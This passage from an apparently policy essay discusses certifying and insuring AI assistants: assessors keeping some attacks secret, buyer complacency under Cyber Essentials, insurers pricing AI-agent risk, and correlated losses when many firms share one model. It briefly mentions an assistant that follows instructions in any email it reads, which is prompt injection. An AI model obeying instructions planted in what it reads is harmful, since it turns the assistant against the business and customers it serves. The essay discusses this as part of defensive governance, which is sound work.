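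Vendors can also run published tests before the laboratory does, so a planned assessment can lead them to improve a product in advance. But AI developers can train their defences on a published set of attacks, so an assessor should publish the kinds of attack it will try and keep some of the actual attacks secret.

### Whether a pass makes people careless

Limited evidence from Cyber Essentials shows no sign of widespread complacency among certified organisations. Certificate holders rated their worry about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never been certified, according to Pye Tait Consulting. About three-quarters of certificate holders had also taken security measures beyond the required controls. The scheme might not have caused this, since worried firms may be more likely to seek certificates.

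Buyers are more likely to become careless. In the same survey, 75 per cent of certificate holders had more confidence in working with certified suppliers, and 48 per cent spent less time checking them. Saving time is one of the main reasons to have certificates, but a supplier could have all five Cyber Essentials controls in place and still sell an assistant that follows instructions in any email it reads. Buyers therefore still have reason to ask about prompt injection when a supplier holds the certificate.

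Publishing the scope on the certificate's first page would help. If buyers could read there that nobody had tested the AI assistant, they would know what they still had to ask. Such limits are now often in documents that buyers rarely open.

### Insurers as a further check

A certifier usually keeps its fee when a certified system fails, but an insurer pays for the loss, so it has a strong reason to care whether a control works. An insurer covering the online shop against forbidden refunds could charge less if the shop used the gate, which on the shop's figures cuts the expected loss by at least four-fifths. The insurer could also insist on testing the gate, because it would lose money if the shop had documented the gate but not put it in place.

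Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recommend that insurers do this for AI agents. Insurers would review audit reports, require testers to attack the agents before and during the policy, and use the results to set prices. The paper points out that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. Some of the authors have a commercial interest in the proposal. Several work for insurers, and the lead author works for the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, which would benefit if insurers demanded audits.

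Insurers also won't demand much of their customers if they don't know they are covering AI risk, or if they overestimate how well customers manage it. Most losses from AI agents currently fall under existing cyber and liability policies that don't mention AI, and insurers haven't priced in those losses. In surveys cited by Trout and colleagues, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses said they had mature governance for autonomous agents.

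Insurers could use claims data to correct such misjudgements, but they have very little of it. If 100 insured assistants each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious loss in a year, the insurer should expect one claim. It would need many years of claims to tell whether a control had halved the risk. By then the systems in the data would be obsolete, because the length of task that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest using test scores in place of some of the missing claims data. This is sensible, but the insurer would then rely on the same assessments it needed claims data to check.

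Correlated losses are a bigger problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing €100,000 in a year. If the losses are independent, it expects about ten claims a year, totalling €1 million, and €1.8 million would be enough in 99 years out of 100. Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone finds an attack that works on every one of them. The average annual loss is still €1 million, but on average there are no claims in 99 years out of 100 and €100 million of claims in the other year. Few insurers would want to keep that much money ready for a single product.

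The second case is exaggerated, but three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses they can't yet insure, such as those caused by a failure at a model supplier. This protects insurers from bankruptcy, but it also removes their financial reason to look for weaknesses that could affect all their customers at once.
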